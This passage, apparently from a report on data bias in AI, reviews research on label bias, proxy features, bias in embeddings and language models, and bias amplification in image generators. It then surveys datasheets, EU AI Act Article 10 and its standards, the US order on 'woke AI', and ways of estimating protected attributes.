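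In the Adult data, the favourable label is an income above $50,000. A gap of 0.08 between the sexes means the share of high earners the model identifies is 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. The table gives averages over ten runs. "Flipped" means that the researchers changed favourable labels in the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. The AUC measures how well the other features predict the protected attribute.

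| Dataset and attribute | Proxy AUC | Gap, original data | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | above 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
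| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the women from Adult's training data left the gap at 0.09, and removing all of them raised it to 0.21. Flipping the labels of only 20% of the high-earning women had the same effect. Removing women probably matters so little here because the features predict the label in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn from men most of what it needs to predict women's labels. Where the features predict the label differently across groups, a model can perform badly on a missing group, as happened with Hispanic women in the COMPAS coverage experiment.

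Wrong labels did the most damage where proxies were strong, as in the medical image experiments described earlier. Suppose the officers in the loan file had refused 60% of the women who would have repaid, instead of a third. If the features reveal sex, creditworthy men score 1.00 and creditworthy women 0.40, so a cut-off of 0.5 approves all the men and rejects all the women, and the gap is 1. If the features don't reveal sex, every creditworthy applicant scores (360 + 72)/540 = 0.80, so the lender approves them all and the gap is zero.

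The eight rows of the table differ in many ways besides their proxies, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a dataset. They removed features from Adult one at a time, in order of their correlation with sex, strongest first. With each removal, flipped labels widened the gap less.

Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between the groups is small. In the COMPAS, Folktables and German credit data, wrong labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups, so the gap grew less than it would have if only one group's rate had fallen.

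Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better than including it. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight cases. But in five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across runs, so the evidence is weak.

The researchers call their test data "unbiased", meaning only that it was a random sample of the original dataset, without the errors they had added. The COMPAS test labels, for example, still count arrests as crimes. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the added errors, not of those already in the original data. A developer whose test data comes from the same faulty dataset as the training data could easily miss this effect.

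### How the choice of features changes what a model learns

With text, developers have some control over the strength of proxies, because they choose how to turn the words into numbers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this choice in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as correct. They then created label bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5.

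They trained models on two representations of the same résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters. One consisted mainly of general-purpose text embeddings, with about 1,000 numbers per applicant. The other, a rubric embedding, consisted of a language model's scores for each applicant on 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. The text embeddings predicted an applicant's gender with an AUC of 0.996, and the rubric features with an AUC of 0.617.

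To measure a model's bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. They prove that if the label bias depends only on gender, then for a model that predicts the biased labels as well as its features allow

model's bias = bias with correct labels + 2b × [P(man | male version) − P(man | female version)]

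P(man | male version) is the average probability that the applicant is a man, given the features of the male version. For the text embeddings, the difference in brackets was 0.91 and the bias with correct labels was −0.64. With b at 2.5, the formula gives −0.64 + 5 × 0.91 = 3.9 points in favour of the male version, a large gap since most applicants score between 10 and 17. If the model admitted the top 20%, it would admit almost no women. Changing names and pronouns hardly affects the rubric features, so for them the difference in brackets is close to zero, and the rubric models showed virtually no bias at any value of b.

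Removing the names and pronouns before computing the text embeddings worked less well. The remaining text still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.813, so a model could learn part of the label bias.

The figure of −0.64 means the text model slightly favoured women even when it learned from correct labels. The estimate is uncertain (±0.56), but Isley and colleagues have a plausible explanation. If the embeddings miss something that matters for admission and is more common among women, the model uses signs of gender as a proxy for it. In that case, the model would be biased even though a check of the labels would find nothing wrong.

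Adding the text embeddings to the rubric features improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original scores, which is consistent with the proof by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

A rubric can't remove a bias that depends on one of its own features. When the researchers simulated officers who favoured degrees in economics, business and engineering, the rubric models still treated the male and female versions alike, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew. The study covers only one programme, and the original scores may be biased.

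### From word vectors to applications

Language researchers hoped that a quick test of word vectors would predict the behaviour of any program that used them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with two embedding programs, word2vec and fastText, and two applications. One application works out which person a pronoun refers to, and may wrongly link "she" to the secretary instead of the doctor. The other detects hate speech in English and Spanish.

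To create embeddings with many levels of bias, the researchers either removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted stereotypes, or moved the vectors after training. For each embedding, they computed the WEAT effect size and measured how much better the application worked for one group than for another.

The researchers found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. In the pronoun task, WEAT and application bias had a moderate positive correlation in word2vec embeddings and none in fastText embeddings. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with bias in the share of abusive tweets the program caught when the researchers moved the vectors, but negatively when they changed the text. A developer who lowered the WEAT score by editing the text could therefore have made this application more biased.

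Mismatched word lists may explain some of this. The WEATs compared careers with family, and mathematics or science with the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations such as doctor and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with words taken from each application's test data. The correlations were then moderate to high for some applications, but still close to zero for others, so even with matched words, WEAT isn't a dependable substitute for testing the application.

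Language models added another stage. A developer could take a model that someone else had pretrained on a huge amount of text and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) examined how much of the bias from pretraining survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model identified surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography had originally used "he" as when it had used "she". Correcting the pretrained model before fine-tuning barely changed this ratio, however strong the correction. Even a version without any pretraining had much the same pattern of errors.

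The fine-tuning data predicted those errors far better. Across occupations, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. But when Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's errors stayed almost the same. They point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change how the remaining biographies describe men and women.

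### Newer language models

People now adapt most language models by writing a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared the bias of four Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with and without a prompt. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often the model linked the occupation to "he" than to "she" when interpreting a pronoun. The scores with and without a prompt correlated at 0.94 or higher.

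This is an easier test than Steed's, because the model, the sentences and the measure were the same both times. The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, a prompt without examples cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the same occupations remained the most skewed.

Researchers can link a model's behaviour to its training data only if the developer publishes both the model and the data, so the 2026 studies that do this use small open models rather than the leading commercial ones. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that stereotypes common in a model's training text tend to be stronger in the model. It also compared 25 models that differed only in their mix of training data, scoring each by how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

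The choice of training data had a small and inconsistent effect on the models' bias scores. On one standard test, models trained on five blends of two large text collections all scored between 61.0% and 63.5%. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on another test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for a different one. Leaving out text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both tests, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other.

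Chance had effects of a similar size. When ten models were trained on identical data and differed only in their random starting points, their overall scores on one test spanned 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.4. No measurement of the data could have predicted those differences. Data may still matter, because collections of mostly web text probably contain much the same stereotypes. But a developer who picks the collection with the slightly better bias score shouldn't expect a less biased model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) has a similar limit, because both of its collections mention men more than women. It reports that models trained on them also leaned towards men, but the results don't show what a balanced collection would have done.

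Later stages of training can push a model in the opposite direction from its data. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four successive versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't state the workers' gender. Each stage of post-training made female characters more common. By the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the pretrained version, which would turn an even split into 76% women.

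The data for the first of these stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Anyone who had counted those mentions would have predicted a shift towards men. Part of the rise may come from the prompts, because the pretrained version continued a first-person text while the later ones followed an instruction. That difference can't explain why the share kept rising through the next two stages, which used the same instruction. But Gadhia and colleagues counted words only in the first stage's data, so the cause may be in the data for the other two.

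### Pictures and their captions

The best evidence that counts in training data predict a model's behaviour comes from pictures. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and developers have used it to train CLIP models, which match pictures with text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in these pictures. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or shared a bounding box with someone else.

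The researchers studied more than 2,000 words for social categories, such as "sailor" or "client". For each word, they took the pictures that had it in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men, using a method much like a WEAT. The two figures had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures they used to represent men and women. For Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, they compared the share of women in the data with the share in the pictures it produced, and the correlation was 0.80.

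Girrbach and colleagues' main result is that counts in the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The figure comes from squaring these correlations, so it is the share of the variation between categories that the counts account for. As with occupations and word vectors, a model could exaggerate every imbalance and still show a high correlation.

These counts leave out indirect links through shared neighbouring words, which may explain part of the remaining variation. The tests for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

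### When a model exaggerates its data

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao and colleagues, 2017) showed that models predicting several connected labels at once amplified the gender bias in the collection they were trained on. One possible cause appears in the original loan table, where a cut-off of 0.5 turned approval rates of 60% for men and 40% for women into 100% and zero. Similarly, if two-thirds of the people cooking in the training pictures are women, a program that has to name one gender for an unclear picture of someone cooking will do best by always answering "woman". According to Gadhia and colleagues, Thaler and colleagues found in 2026 that an earlier OLMo model also amplified the links between gender and occupation in its training text.

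A program that generates pictures doesn't have to give the likeliest answer every time, so it is less obvious why it should amplify anything. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for the reason in Stable Diffusion. For each of 62 occupations, they calculated

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

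In the paper's example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% in the generated pictures, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations was 12.6 points.

Most of this came from comparing unlike texts. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the training captions did, especially when it was unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones, much as writers specify "male nurse". Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. The more closely the captions resembled the prompts, the less amplification remained:

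| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.7 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Only similar captions that don't state gender | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions identify the person as a man or a woman, and the model's output nearly always matched. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.1 points, which is still small.

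The mismatch explains the amplification, but users still write short prompts, and one in ten of the engineers they see will be a woman. To predict that from the data, a developer has to count the captions that resemble those prompts. Small differences in wording also matter. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

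## What documentation and law ask of training data

Counting captions or loan approvals doesn't show why someone collected the data or who they left out. Only the people who made the dataset can supply those facts, and some rules now require developers to find them out. The rules are based on different ideas of bias, so complying with one doesn't guarantee complying with another.

### Datasheets

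In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a written description, as electronic components do. To write a datasheet, the dataset's creators answer questions in prose about why they made it, who paid for it, what each row represents, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses they advise against.

For the loan file, the answers could reveal things that no calculation on the table could. Someone would have to ask each branch for its records to say whether the file holds every application, and might discover the forgotten system. The answer about labels would show that "no loan" records an officer's decision, not a failure to repay. But prejudiced officers are unlikely to describe themselves as prejudiced, and the file's creators may know nothing about the women who never applied. A datasheet is therefore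 better at exposing selection bias and badly chosen labels than at exposing label bias, and it does not define bias.

Many dataset creators skip the most useful part of the documentation, the section on biases and limitations. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards, which are similar to datasheets but shorter, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the popular group, the section on biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The study measured whether people wrote something, not whether it was accurate, so these figures probably make the documentation look better than it is.

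### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act turns some of the datasheet's questions into legal duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must keep track of the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine it for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against any they find.

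Under the requirement for complete and correct data, bias is an error in the records. The duty to examine the data covers biases identified by their consequences, as in the work of Caliskan and colleagues, but the developer has to foresee those consequences before anyone suffers them. The article contains no metric or threshold.

For the invented lender, the lost branch records would make the file incomplete, and the officers' refusals would make the label a poor measure of creditworthiness. The file in the two-product history has no errors, but the lender still has to ask whether a model trained on it would discriminate unlawfully. EU equality law generally prohibits a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so the question of which causes are legitimate arises again.

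A regulator can find that a firm has discriminated even if the firm's algorithm only follows a pattern in people's behaviour. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job advertisements on Facebook. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the advertisers hadn't targeted either sex. Facebook's owner, Meta, told the French equality regulator that the algorithm simply selects the people most interested. The regulator still found discrimination, as a Dutch equality body had done earlier.

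Developers don't have to comply with Article 10 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its duties to 2 December 2027 for fields such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

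### Permission to use sensitive data

The permission to use sensitive data for bias checks, on the other hand, already applies. EU data protection law generally forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A new Article 4a, which replaces a paragraph of Article 10, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to meet all of these conditions:

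- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
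- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

Sex and age are not special categories, so the lender could compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. To compare ethnic groups, it would have to meet all six conditions. The first is easier to meet than it looks, because synthetic data can reproduce a link between ethnicity and refusals only if it was made from real data that contained the link. The requirement to delete the data is more of a problem, since a lender that retrains its model next year may have to collect the data again.

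The Omnibus extended the permission to firms that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but did not require them to look for bias. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the EU's data protection bodies wanted the permission limited to cases where bias poses a sufficiently serious risk. The final text limits it to cases of strict necessity where the bias is likely to have one of the effects listed in Article 10.

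### Standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into procedures. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that developers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard took effect on 14 October 2026.

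The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. It opened for public comment in October, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a November version. The draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This resembles Danks and London's idea that bias is deviation from a named standard, and here the developer helps name that standard. DIN also lists a companion draft on dataset quality, which will define metrics for representativeness, completeness and correctness.

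In the meantime, developers can use several published documents, though these don't carry the same legal presumption. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) covers sources of bias, such as labelling and unrepresentative samples, and the common fairness metrics. The specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in models that predict categories or numbers. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that ETSI, another European standards body, has published 18 data-quality metrics, and that tests on real datasets found gender bias.

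According to Napolitano, the draft bias standard requires developers to identify which groups the system could harm, choose a metric for each risk, and explain the choice. They must also decide before testing how much error they will tolerate. They record all this in a "bias profile" for the authorities. The standard requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes.

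The developer also has to show that the system is acceptable, which is harder than failing to find a problem. Suppose a lender tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, and its model approves 60 of 100 men and 58 of 100 women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −12 to 16 points. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but the lender hasn't shown that the gap is below 5 points. With 10,000 people of each sex and the same approval rates, the interval would be 0.6 to 3.4 points, which would show that the gap is within the lender's limit.

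The main dispute is over how much the developer gets to decide. The argument for leaving the choice of metric open is that no single metric suits every system, and the draft acknowledges that developers can't optimise all the metrics at once. Napolitano objects that people rejected by a system have no right to know in advance which metric or tolerance the developer chose, and that most high-risk systems reach the market without an outside audit. Fixing the tolerance beforehand stops a developer from changing it to fit the result, but only the authorities can check whether it was reasonable.

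Others criticise how the rules were made. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request for the bodies that write the standards to be more open. *Standardised bias?* questions whether such bodies have the legitimacy to settle matters of fundamental rights. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus merely bought time.

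### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats the developer's corrections as the likely source of bias. It covers the outputs, not the training data, of large language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and remain ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, much as Gemini had done with Nazis.

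The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A developer that wants to sell a model to an agency has to supply an acceptable-use policy, documentation such as a model or data card, guidance for users and a way for them to report problems. The guidance sets no threshold for skew in training data, so here, too, much depends on documentation. A separate order that month told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The order criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it could require such changes.

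Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the July order "pretty light touch" because it mainly requires developers to disclose how they steer their models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it would push companies to abandon work on reducing bias, which would make models less accurate.

Wang and colleagues found that instructions meant to reduce bias led models to deny real differences between groups, which is the fault the order describes. But leaving a model alone doesn't make it truthful either. ChatGPT wrote résumés in which women were younger and less experienced than men. The neutrality requirement is harder to apply than the truth requirement because no reference data can show whether an answer about a disputed value is neutral.

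The European and American approaches conflict less than they appear to. Suppose women are 15% of engineers but appear in only 10% of a model's pictures of engineers. Raising their share to 15% would make the pictures more accurate, which fits both approaches. Raising it to 50% could count as manipulation under the American order, while Article 10 neither requires nor forbids it. The conflict is sharpest over accurate patterns, which the order protects but European law may still prohibit a firm from using.

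### Getting the protected attributes

Most checks for bias in a dataset require knowing who belongs to which group, and firms often don't know. American rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex, with mortgages the main exception. In Europe, Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, devotes a section to gaps in the data needed to measure bias. A firm can ask people to volunteer this information, but those who answer may differ from those who refuse.

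Michael Veale and Reuben Binns suggested in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data. The firm would send the third party the model's decisions and get back only the results of the bias check. But a lender that collected applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a may not pass that data to anyone else. The third party could instead collect the ethnicity data itself, for example with people's explicit consent, but it would need its own legal basis, and the volunteers might again be unrepresentative.

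The other option is to estimate the attribute. Suppose the lender in the original table guesses sex from first names and misclassifies 10% of each sex, whether or not the applicants were approved. It would count 336 approvals among 570 supposed men (59%) and 144 among 330 supposed women (44%). The measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 15.

For race, American regulators and lenders have combined surnames with addresses:

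P(group | surname, district) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(district | group)

If 60% of people with a given surname are Black and 40% are white, and a district is home to 3% of all Black people and 1% of all white people, the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is (0.6 × 3)/(0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) = 82%. The formula assumes that within each group, surnames don't vary by district. In the EU, such an estimate may be sensitive data, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special categories of data include information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic.

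Errors in these estimates can also exaggerate a gap. In this invented example, the lender knows only the district:

| District | Black applicants | White applicants | Approval rate for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 200 | 100 | 40% |
| Wealthier | 100 | 200 | 70% |

The true approval rates are 50% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. If the lender assigns everyone to the larger group in their district, it gets 40% and 70%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 30. It could instead count each person in the poorer district as two-thirds Black and each person in the wealthier one as one-third Black. This weighted method gives the correct 10 points, but only because race makes no difference within a district. If officers approved Black applicants at a rate 10 points lower than their white neighbours, while each district's overall rate stayed the same, the true gap would be about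 19 points. The weighted estimate would still be 10, because it misses unequal treatment within districts, which is what the lender was looking for.

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) found the same tendencies in real mortgage applications. Assigning people to their most likely group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while the weighted method tended to understate it. They could measure these errors because mortgage lenders record applicants' race. Other lenders would need at least a sample of applicants who had stated their race to do the same.
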